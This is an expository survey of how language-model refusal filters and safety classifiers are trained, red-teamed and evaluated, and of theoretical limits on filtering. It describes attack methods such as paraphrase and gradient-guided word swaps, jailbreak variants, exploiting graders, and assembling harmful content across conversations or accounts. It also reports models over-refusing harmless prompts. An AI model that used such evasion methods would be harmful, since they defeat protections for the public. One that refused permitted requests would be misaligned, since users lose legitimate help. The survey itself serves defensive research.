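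Even an exact solution with a low value would not limit the number of missed attacks. The term $-\ell_{\text{key}}$ is the logarithm of the probability that the detector repeats the key. Markov's inequality gave a limit for cross-entropy because that loss is never negative, but this term has no lower limit. Suppose one detector repeats the key with probability 99% on one contaminated text, which therefore gets through, and $e^{-20}$ on another. Its average logarithm is −10.0. A second detector with a probability of 1% on both texts catches both, but its average is only −4.6, so minimizing the average favors the first detector.

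The training doesn't solve the inner problem exactly either. To save computation, Liu, Jia and colleagues restrict the simulated attacker to one connecting string for all examples in a round, and they search for that string approximately. They acknowledge that this may make the attacker weaker. The search therefore underestimates the worst loss, as PGD does, and provides no guarantee against stronger attacks.

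In tests on nine existing attacks, the detector missed at most 7% of contaminated texts and raised almost no false alarms. It also did well against attackers who knew everything except the key, as long as the hidden instruction was for a different task from the application's own. It did worse when the two tasks were the same, for example when the application sorts spam and the attacker only wants one message mislabeled. The attacker then needs no foreign instruction, and the hidden text is an ordinary adversarial example.

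### The equilibrium theorem

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. One language model plays both sides, writing adversarial prompts as the attacker and answering them as the defender. A reward model gives each exchange a score $r$ between −1 and 1, which is negative if the reply is harmful. The attacker $A$ tries to lower the average score and the defender $D$ tries to raise it:

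$$\min_A \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim A,\; v \sim D(y)}\,[\,r(y,v)\,],$$

where $y$ is a prompt and $v$ the reply. Their theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the defender's reply to every possible prompt has a score of at least zero and is therefore safe.

The theorem assumes that a plain refusal scores zero. At equilibrium, neither side can improve its result by changing its strategy. The average score therefore can't be negative, because the defender would do better by refusing everything. No single prompt can give a negative score either, because the attacker would do better by sending that prompt every time.

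If the defender's replies are random, this argument limits only their average score. Suppose the defender answers some prompt helpfully 60% of the time, scoring 1, and harmfully 40% of the time, scoring −1. The average is 0.2, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing this prompt over one that scores zero. The theorem also relies on the reward model to determine what is safe.

The theorem's main limitation is that it describes an equilibrium, and training may stop far from one or cycle without reaching one, as in the earlier example with two spam filters. After self-play, the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful replies to 37.2% of the adversarial prompts in one collection, down from 74.2%. Another attack, spread over several turns of conversation, succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. At an equilibrium with an accurate reward model and consistent replies, both figures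 would be zero. Liu, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach and present the theorem as a description of their method's end point.

The game they train on also differs from the one in the theorem. Refusing a harmful prompt earns a positive reward instead of zero, and the attacker gets extra rewards that the defender doesn't lose, such as for keeping the original request's intent. Both players share one set of parameters, so neither can change its behaviour alone, although the definition of an equilibrium assumes that each can. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) likewise trains one model in both roles with opposite rewards and says that this forces it towards an equilibrium between attack and defence. This claim is a hope about where training leads and doesn't prove anything about the trained model.

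A trained model could still have a guarantee if it were provably close to an equilibrium. Suppose neither the model nor the attacker could gain more than 0.1 by changing its behaviour. The model's average score would then be at least −0.1, because refusing everything scores zero, and its score on any single prompt would be at least −0.2. But proving the attacker's limit would mean solving the inner maximisation again, this time over every prompt that anyone could write, to show that none lowers the score more than 0.1 below the average.

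## How much does adversarial training help a refusal filter when nothing is proved?

Developers usually can't prove that a refusal filter withstands every attack, so they train it on examples of attacks and then measure how hard it is to break. This method resembles adversarial training but gives no upper bound on the worst-case loss.

### A filter for violent stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested adversarial training on a harmless substitute for a dangerous task. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. They trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it on the results.

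In the first round, contractors wrote examples describing injuries that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, and a program kept the paraphrases that the classifier still scored as safe. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the largest embedding gradients and ranked possible replacements by how much they lowered the classifier's score. This method resembles the best of Lei and colleagues' searches, except that a person checks that the text still describes an injury.

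| Source of attacks | Training examples | Share that labellers judged injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors alone | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Contractors with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The labellers' check mattered because many of the classifier's supposed failures were correct decisions. Keeping only the paraphrases that the classifier passes favours those that no longer describe an injury. If Ziegler and colleagues had labelled all the kept paraphrases as injurious, they would have trained the classifier to block harmless text.

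They then chose the lowest blocking threshold that left the quality of the stories almost unchanged. Raters compared filtered and unfiltered continuations, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the filtered ones' win rate had to be at least 48%, where 50% means no difference. This allowed a threshold of about 0.2%, and the filter blocked any text that scored above it. It blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations, but the story generator could write replacements. A refusal filter has less room to block harmless text, because its users want an answer to a particular question.

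After the classifier was trained on all three kinds of attack, contractors with the tool needed 26 minutes on average to find a failure, up from 13. Without the tool they needed 44 minutes, up from 20 (95% confidence interval for the increase, 1.5 to 3.5 times). On ordinary stories, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious continuations both before and after this training, so a test on ordinary text would have shown no benefit.

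Most attacks that beat the final classifier also beat the earlier ones, which suggests that training removed some weaknesses without adding many new ones. The failures contractors still found were mostly mild or ambiguous, but Ziegler and colleagues found more serious ones, including direct injuries, when they used the tool themselves. Someone with the contractors' skill would still find about two failures in an hour.

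### Generating attacks from written rules

Contractors write slowly, so Sharma and colleagues used language models to generate most of the training data for Constitutional Classifiers. They began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids content about purifying restricted ones. A model without safety training wrote prompts and replies for each category.

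Programs then varied these texts by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, alone or in combination. A language model also wrote new attacks from descriptions of known ones. Ordinary harmless texts in the training data helped limit false alarms. At a fixed false-alarm rate, larger classifiers generally caught more attacks, as did classifiers trained on more data and more kinds of variation.

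This procedure samples attacks but doesn't solve the inner maximisation. Let $Q$ be the distribution of generated alterations $a$ of a harmful request $q$. If all of them lie in the perturbation set, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim Q}\big[L(\theta, a(q), 1)\big] \;\leq\; \max_{z \in \mathcal{U}(q)} L(\theta, z, 1).$$

Adversarial training lowers the average loss over the attacks that the generator produces, but a guarantee needs a limit on the worst-case loss. An attack that the generator produces once in a million draws contributes only a millionth of its loss to the average.

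PGD and greedy search also underestimate the maximum, but they search for inputs that the current classifier gets wrong, as Ziegler and colleagues' contractors did. Sampling from known techniques is closer to the data augmentation that gave Jia and colleagues' classifiers little certified accuracy. But the sample is much better targeted than random word swaps, because it contains techniques that have worked against real models.

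### What each classifier reads

Separate classifiers for prompts and replies can both miss an exchange that looks harmful only as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced them with an exchange classifier, which reads each reply in the context of its prompt. This increased the computation required by half, because a larger model now had to read every reply.

A cascade reduced the compute needed by having a classifier that uses little compute check every exchange and send suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. The first stage can raise many false alarms because they lead only to a second check, not to a refusal. But the second stage never checks an attack that the first one misses, so the cascade can't catch more attacks than its first stage does.

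In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model has already computed while reading the prompt and writing the reply. It adds almost no computation. The probe scores every token, so a single false peak could send a long harmless exchange to the second stage. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens during training. They also weight the loss at each token $t$ by its averaged score $\bar z_t$:

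$$L = \sum_t w_t\,\ell(y,\bar z_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and $\tau$ is a temperature, which they set to 1. Suppose the probe gives a harmful reply's harmless opening a score of −4 and its harmful passage a score of 2. A plain average gives a loss of 2.07, mostly because the probe scored the opening as harmless. The weighted loss is 0.14, because the harmful passage gets 99.8% of the weight. If the whole exchange were harmless, the same weights would raise the loss to 2.12, because nearly all the weight would be on the passage the probe wrongly scored as harmful.

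### Failures, refusals and cost

The 2025 red-team test, in which people try to break a system so that its developers can fix it, involved about 183 active participants. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), but warn that the self-reported hours behind this estimate may be too high. None of the 113 reports described a universal jailbreak that beat the classifiers. One seemed to, but it succeeded because a programming error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply.

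The prototype in this test refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable. A later version refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the unguarded model and needed 23.7% more computation. It cut the success rate of new automated attacks from 86% to under 5%, but human testers did not attack it. The 2025 results therefore don't show that one system can both withstand determined human attackers and rarely refuse ordinary requests.

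Cunningham and colleagues tested systems with low refusal rates against human attacks. A serious failure again means a single attack that drew out sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. Compute in the table is relative to their version of the older two-classifier system.

| System | Attack queries | Serious failures | Failures per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
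|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The savings are large, and the final system refused only one request in 2,000 during a month of real traffic. The gain in robustness is less certain because there were few failures. If the first and last systems had the same true failure rate, and queries were independent, the last would still do at least this well about 15% of the time. The guarded model also differed between tests, and Cunningham and colleagues replaced half the questions and changed the rewards for the last two systems.

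### Old benchmarks and new prompts

Independent comparisons have mostly covered filters that anyone can download. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The most accurate filter overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, labelled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

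Part of the gap for some filters comes from the mix of prompts. The public set contained 500 harmless prompts and 800 harmful ones, while only 10 of the new prompts were harmless. A filter that passes nearly everything therefore scores higher on the public set than on the new one, even if it detects harmful prompts equally well in both. The last two columns of the table give estimated accuracy (%) on harmful prompts alone, assuming each filter passed harmless prompts at the same rate in both sets.

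| Filter | All public | All new | Harmful public | Harmful new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 91 | 30 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 85 | 38 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 83 | 44 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 50 | 48 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 22 | 19 |

The three best filters still lose 39 to 61 points, but the gap for LlamaGuard-3-8B, which did badly on both sets, shrinks from 26 points to about 3.

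Young suggests that developers may have trained their filters on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the data can't prove it. The new prompts may also be harder, because Young wrote them to disguise harmful requests as professional ones. At least one published example reads like a routine question from a supplier, which a filter could reasonably let through. The result therefore shows that a high score on public prompts may not carry over to disguised requests, but it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from memorised benchmarks.

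Two of the filters sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Young's automated check found such replies in 13.6% of one filter's outputs and 11.1% of the other's. A filter built from a chat model can thus fail by returning neither label, which the two-label definition of a classifier doesn't allow for.

Retraining can greatly improve a filter's benchmark score, but it can also cause more false alarms. Lin, You and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect-Guard*, trained LlamaGuard-3-8B on 1,000 examples to write a short analysis of each prompt before giving its verdict. The retrained filter caught 92.1% of disguised harmful prompts in one public test, up from 51.3%, but it also flagged 15% of harmless prompts, up from about 5%. Half of the training examples came from the same collection as the test, and nobody tried new attacks on the retrained filter, so the result may not hold for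 other kinds of disguise.

### When the judge is wrong

Tests of refusal filters often use another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful. Let $a$ be the true share of attacks that succeed, $s$ the share of harmful replies that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of harmless replies that it wrongly calls harmful. The reported success rate is

$$r = s\,a + f\,(1-a).$$

Suppose $s$ is 90%, $f$ is 5%, and 2% of attacks succeed. The reported rate is then 6.7%. If better training halves the true rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only to 5.9%, because most of the replies the judge flags as harmful are false positives. A judge that misses many harmful replies would instead make a weak filter look strong.

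If $s$ and $f$ are known, a tester can recover the true rate as $(r-f)/(s-f)$. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' accuracy changes with the attack, the model under attack and the subject of the request. In that study, human labelers agreed with one automated judge on only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 replies it had labeled harmful.

Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. They might do better on the full range of replies, because the study left out everything the first judge labeled safe, including most plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The remaining replies are largely ones that are hard for automated judges to classify.

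Judges' mistakes can also change which attack looks strongest. An attack that produces thousands of replies has thousands of chances for a harmless one to be wrongly flagged. In one comparison, *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. The attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after this correction.

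That correction suits an attack that produces one flagged reply per request. When a request produces several, at least one is more likely to be harmful. If the judge's precision is 22% and its errors are independent, five flagged replies include a harmful one 71% of the time. The corrected rates also leave out harmful replies that the first judge missed, because nobody labelled those.

The red-team tests of Constitutional Classifiers avoid some of these problems by comparing each answer with a list of technical details that an unguarded model would provide. But Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants mainly exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that happened to contain many of the listed details. The researchers believe many of these answers were much less useful than their grades indicated. In that test, grading errors probably made the filter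 look weaker than it was.

### What hours without a failure support

A long search that finds nothing gives a statistical limit if failures turn up at a constant rate. With a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of finding none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$\lambda \leq \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

Testers spent 4,720 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which puts the upper limit on the discovery rate at one per 1,576 hours of similar effort. At that limit, 1,000 people who each spent 100 hours attacking the same system would find about 63. The final system in Cunningham and colleagues' tests had one serious failure in about 1,736 hours, which gives a weaker limit of one per 366 hours.

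Hours from different people don't simply add up, though. The 183 active participants in the first test spent an average of about 26 hours each. One person found the only universal attack on the later exchange classifier after 100 hours. If an attack takes one person 100 hours of continuous learning, a test in which everyone stops after 26 hours won't find it, however many people take part. Skill matters too, as Ziegler and colleagues showed when they found worse failures than their contractors had.

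The limit also assumes that future attackers will search the way past ones did. The calculation for 1,000 certified texts could use independent draws from a fixed distribution, but attackers choose each attempt after seeing which earlier ones failed. They can also share what they learn and use better tools. A defence generally does worse in tests where attackers adapt to it than in tests that replay earlier attacks.

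Attacks that have beaten a refusal filter are useful training data, but they are a poor sample of future attacks. Retraining a filter on every known attack can reduce its failure rate on those attacks to zero while leaving its failure rate on new ones almost unchanged. Developers can better estimate the failure rate on new attacks by testing the filter after each round of training, using new questions and testers who know how the filter works, but the result still applies only to the amount and kind of effort those testers made.

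## What can no filter guarantee?

A certificate holds against any attacker who stays inside the perturbation set, so a larger set covers more attacks. But beyond a certain size, no classifier can be right on the whole set, whatever data and computing power its developers have.

A refusal filter should pass "How do I kill moths?" and block "How do I kill mothers?", which differ by two inserted letters. No filter can do this and also treat every text within one character edit of each question the same way as the question itself. "How do I kill mothes?" is one edit from both, so the filter would have to pass it as a misspelling of the first and block it as a misspelling of the second.

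In general, let $h$ be a harmful text and $b$ a harmless one. If some text $z$ lies within distance $r$ of both, then $z$ belongs to both perturbation sets, and any decision about it is an error for one of them. With 1 as the label for harmful texts, every classifier $f$ has

$$\ell_{\mathcal{U}}(f;(h,1)) + \ell_{\mathcal{U}}(f;(b,0)) \;\geq\; 1.$$

Such a $z$ can exist only if $h$ and $b$ are at most $2r$ apart. Under edit distance, this condition is also sufficient, because a shortest series of edits from $h$ to $b$ passes through a text at most $r$ edits from each. It may not be sufficient when the allowed changes come from lists of substitute words. If the lists for "moths" and "mothers" have no word in common, no allowed substitutions turn the two questions into the same text, however similar their spelling.

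### Short prompts and false refusals

Ten or fewer word edits can turn any prompt of up to ten words into any other such prompt. No filter can therefore be robust at a radius of five words on both a harmful and a harmless prompt of that size. Voting can certify this radius on a long news story, but a five-word radius makes no sense for a short question.

A developer can drop the guarantee for harmless prompts and keep it for harmful ones. The filter must then block every prompt within $r$ of each harmful prompt the guarantee covers. At a radius of one word, if the guarantee covers "How do I kill mothers?", the filter must also block "How do I kill moths?", "How do I kill weeds?" and "How do I kill time?" Erase-and-check causes fewer such refusals because its guarantee covers only attacks that add tokens.

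*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts, each made by minimally editing a different safe one. One pair contrasts killing a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, with killing a person. If the radius is large enough that both prompts in every pair can be changed into the same text, any filter makes at least one robust error per pair. Its robust accuracy on the 450 prompts therefore can't exceed 250/450, or 55.6%, which a filter that passes everything already achieves.

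Without an attacker, the pairs of safe and unsafe prompts are not especially hard to tell apart. In these 2023 tests, GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe prompts and refused all but one of the unsafe prompts. Llama 2, with its original built-in instructions, did not fully comply with any unsafe prompt, but it fully refused 38% of the safe ones. Since both models received the same prompts, Llama 2's extra refusals were avoidable. Röttger and colleagues suggest that the models reacted to words such as "kill" regardless of context.

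Later work also finds errors close to the boundary between harmful and harmless. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), the harmful prompts that three models still answered were closer to a classifier's boundary than those the tested method got them to refuse. The harmless prompts that the models newly refused were also closer to it than the harmless ones they still answered. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) warns that training on harmful prompts can extend refusals to harmless prompts on the same topic. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that most tests of false refusals judge each prompt separately and don't check whether rewording it changes the decision. Such tests would miss part of this problem.

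### Can the perturbation set follow the meaning?

The robust loss assumes that every allowed change preserves the correct label. If this holds, the sets of allowed variants of harmful and harmless texts never overlap. A developer might therefore look for a distance measure that puts any two texts with the same label closer together than any two with different labels.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) prove that finding such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. A developer who had the distance, one harmful text and one harmless text could build a perfect filter by giving each new text the label of whichever example is closer.

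With any other distance, a single radius may be both too small and too large. Changing "kill" to "murder" in the question about mothers takes six character edits and leaves it harmful, but deleting two letters turns it into a harmless question about moths. A radius of one excludes the synonym, and a radius of six includes the question about moths.

Tramèr and colleagues showed that a valid certificate can cover such mistakes. They tested a network that classifies handwritten digits, with a certified accuracy of 87% when each pixel may change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, they tried to alter images so that people would see a different digit. People did so for 37% of the images altered by a program and 88% of those the researchers altered by hand. The network's label matched people's on 60% of the program's images and only 12% of the handmade ones. Where the labels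 differed, the network had usually kept the original one, as the certificate guaranteed.

### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Robust classifiers are often less accurate on unaltered inputs. Overlapping perturbation sets make some of this loss unavoidable, but loose bounds, weak training and too little data can also reduce accuracy.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked four image collections for overlap between classes. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes differ by 0.212 at the pixel where they differ most, while attackers in standard tests may change each pixel by only 0.031. The other three collections also had no overlap at the usual limits, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images.

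If all inputs with different labels are more than $2r$ apart, there is a classifier that is both accurate and robust to changes of at most $r$. One such classifier measures the distance from a new input to each class and picks the nearest class. After a change of at most $r$, an input is still within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other. Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the loss of accuracy on the image datasets they studied. Their robust networks did much better on training images than on test images, and dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap for some methods.

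The theorem doesn't show how to find this classifier, and building it would require knowing every input that could occur in each class. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) attributes much of the difficulty to the amount of training data. Even when the images in a collection are separated, an allowed change can alter the label people would give. No two MNIST training images with different labels have overlapping sets at a limit of 0.3, but at that limit Tramèr and colleagues' program changed the digit that people saw in 21% of its attempts.

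Yang and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier theoretical example in which accuracy and robustness do conflict. Each input has one strong clue, which is usually right, and many weak clues that lean slightly towards the correct class. Adding up the weak clues gives almost perfect accuracy. But an attacker who can shift every weak clue by twice the amount it leans can make them all lean towards the wrong class, so a robust classifier has to rely on the strong clue and will be wrong whenever that clue is wrong.

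For text, certificates can put an upper bound on how much of the loss is unavoidable. Ye and colleagues certified 87.4% of film reviews with BERT, while interval bounds certified 79.7% with a convolutional network and the same substitute lists. A classifier can therefore be robust on at least 87.4% of those reviews, so conflicts in the lists force errors on at most 12.6%. The other 7.7 points that the interval method lost must come from its bounds, its training or its smaller network.

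Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested for the conflict directly. Their classifier had to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. One attack replaced words with synonyms to make the classifier change a correct decision. The other replaced one word with an antonym, which usually changes the correct label, and succeeded if the classifier kept its old decision. The table gives BERT's results in per cent.

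| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| Adversarial | 84.4 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| Random synonym swaps (SAFER) | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| Balanced | 84.7 | 25.7 | 34.3 |

SAFER's training gave the best protection against synonym substitutions but made the classifier worse at noticing antonyms, a decline that barely showed in its accuracy on unaltered text. This decline may have occurred because the synonym lists came from ordinary word vectors, which often place antonyms close together, so the lists could have included antonyms as synonyms.

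The conflict can be avoided, though. Adversarial training made the synonym attack succeed less often without making the antonym attack succeed more often. The balanced method, which pulls a text's representation towards its synonym version and pushes it away from its antonym version, improved on ordinary training on every reported measure. Its training used the same kind of antonym swaps as the test, so it may do less well against other changes of meaning.

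Chance patterns in the training data are another avoidable cause of errors. Kuleshov and colleagues point out that when the vocabulary is large and the data limited, many words happen to appear mostly with one label. If half the messages are spam, a neutral word that appears in exactly three of them has a one-in-four chance of appearing only in spam or only in legitimate mail. Among 10,000 such words, about 2,500 would seem to predict the label perfectly. More data removes these chance patterns, but it can't separate two overlapping perturbation sets.

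Robey and colleagues also blame the trade-off on the attacker's surrogate loss, but the surrogate loss can't explain the trade-off for a refusal filter with only two labels.

### Theoretical limits on filtering by meaning

The overlap limit concerns neighbourhoods of particular texts. Other results concern whether a filter can always recognise harmful content. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with prompts and replies that contain computer programs. Suppose a filter must pass every program whose behaviour is acceptable and block the rest. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, shows that no procedure can decide this correctly for every program, unless the rule accepts all behaviour or none. Such problems are called undecidable.

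The theorem assumes unlimited memory and programs of any length, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. If prompts have at most 1,000 tokens, there are finitely many, so a table of correct decisions exists in principle, but it would have up to $10^{5000}$ entries, too many for anyone to build. The theorem also rules out only a filter that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one. A filter that blocks every program it can't verify as harmless would miss nothing harmful, but it would also refuse many harmless programs.

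*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) states that a guard that sees the prompt can be perfect if and only if its policy is decidable, as a ban on listed words is. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) argues that filters which check one reply at a time avoid Rice's theorem but still lack a formal definition of "harmful". Such a filter can still match human judgements most of the time, but any proof that it is correct is relative to somebody's labels.

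Glukhov and colleagues' second result covers replies of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible rewriting to its reply, and that the filter has access only to the reply, with no information about what the recipient can recover from it. Any reply could then be a rewritten harmful one, so a filter that must treat a rewritten text like the original has to permit every reply or none. In effect, the rewritings form a perturbation set so large that it connects every harmless text to a harmful one.

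Their third result concerns harmful content that can be assembled from harmless parts. If a user obtains each part in a separate conversation, a filter can judge every conversation correctly and still fail to prevent the harm. Even zero robust error on single exchanges doesn't protect against this attack. But the user must know which parts to request and how to combine them. Glukhov and colleagues note that very small parts, such as single letters, give the user no new information. Anthropic's developers assume a non-expert attacker, who would often lack the knowledge to assemble the parts.

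### Filters with less computing power than the model

A perfect filter might exist but take too long to run. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider prompt filters that run much faster than the model they guard and cannot access its internal workings. They assume that harmless prompts are varied enough and that some cryptographic puzzles take a minimum time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

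Under these assumptions, they prove that there is a model for which no such filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The filter must then block both kinds at almost the same rate. If it blocks 0.1% of harmless prompts, it catches only about 0.1% of these harmful ones.

Two further theorems cover slower and more capable filters, but only if the model cooperates with the attacker. Another theorem covers filters that read both the prompt and the reply, even if they have more computing power than the model. It assumes that harm is so hard to judge that neither the filter nor the model can check whether a reply is harmful. Ball and colleagues concede that filtering replies is easy when harm is easy to recognise.

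All these theorems show that a troublesome model exists. Ball and colleagues admit that theirs may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often preceded real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million from Ethereum, a system for automated contracts. That history is a good reason for caution, but not evidence that current models behave like the one in the proof. The theorems rule out a method that works for every model, but not a good filter for a particular one, so they don't establish the paper's conclusion that external filters cannot achieve safety.

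### Replies and the assumptions they drop

One reply is that practical attackers may never reach the worst case, since an undecidable problem can be easy to answer in nearly all the cases that occur. This reply no longer requires the filter to be right on every input, and for Ball and colleagues' theorems it also sets aside the contrived model. It is weaker against attackers who search for the hard cases. Glukhov and colleagues cite malware detection, where attackers work to evade detectors and it remains difficult to build a general method of checking what programs do.

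Filters can also read the prompt and reply together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. The filter then sees any instruction to rewrite the reply, which removes an assumption behind Glukhov and colleagues' second result. They accept that the strict version of that result no longer applies, but the problems of undecidability and harmful combinations remain. Reading both texts also avoids Ball and colleagues' theorem about fast prompt filters. Their theorem about replies already assumes that the filter sees both texts, so it still applies unless harm is easy to judge.

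A developer could give the filter as much computing power as the model, which would remove the gap in speed, but Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then keep the untrusted model instead of using the filter in its place. Giving the filter access to the model's internals removes a different assumption and takes much less computing power. The linear probe in Cunningham and colleagues' final system has this access, so theorems about external filters don't cover it, though this doesn't prove that the probe works.

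Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem, with access controls and user monitoring. A monitoring system that checks an account's whole history, rather than each conversation separately, may connect related pieces of information that the user obtained in different conversations. It has no access to what the user obtains from another account or another company's model.

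If a provider limits queries, we no longer have to assume that the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Closing the account after 20 attempts reduces that chance to 2%, but an attacker with 50 accounts again has a 63% chance. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account, and it does little against a prompt that works the first time.

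The most restrictive option is to accept only prompts and replies that the provider has approved in advance, which would make the language model little more than a large lookup table. This option drops the assumption that users can write whatever they like. The provider could in principle check every approved text and every combination of approved texts, although Glukhov and colleagues warn that the number of combinations could make this impractical.
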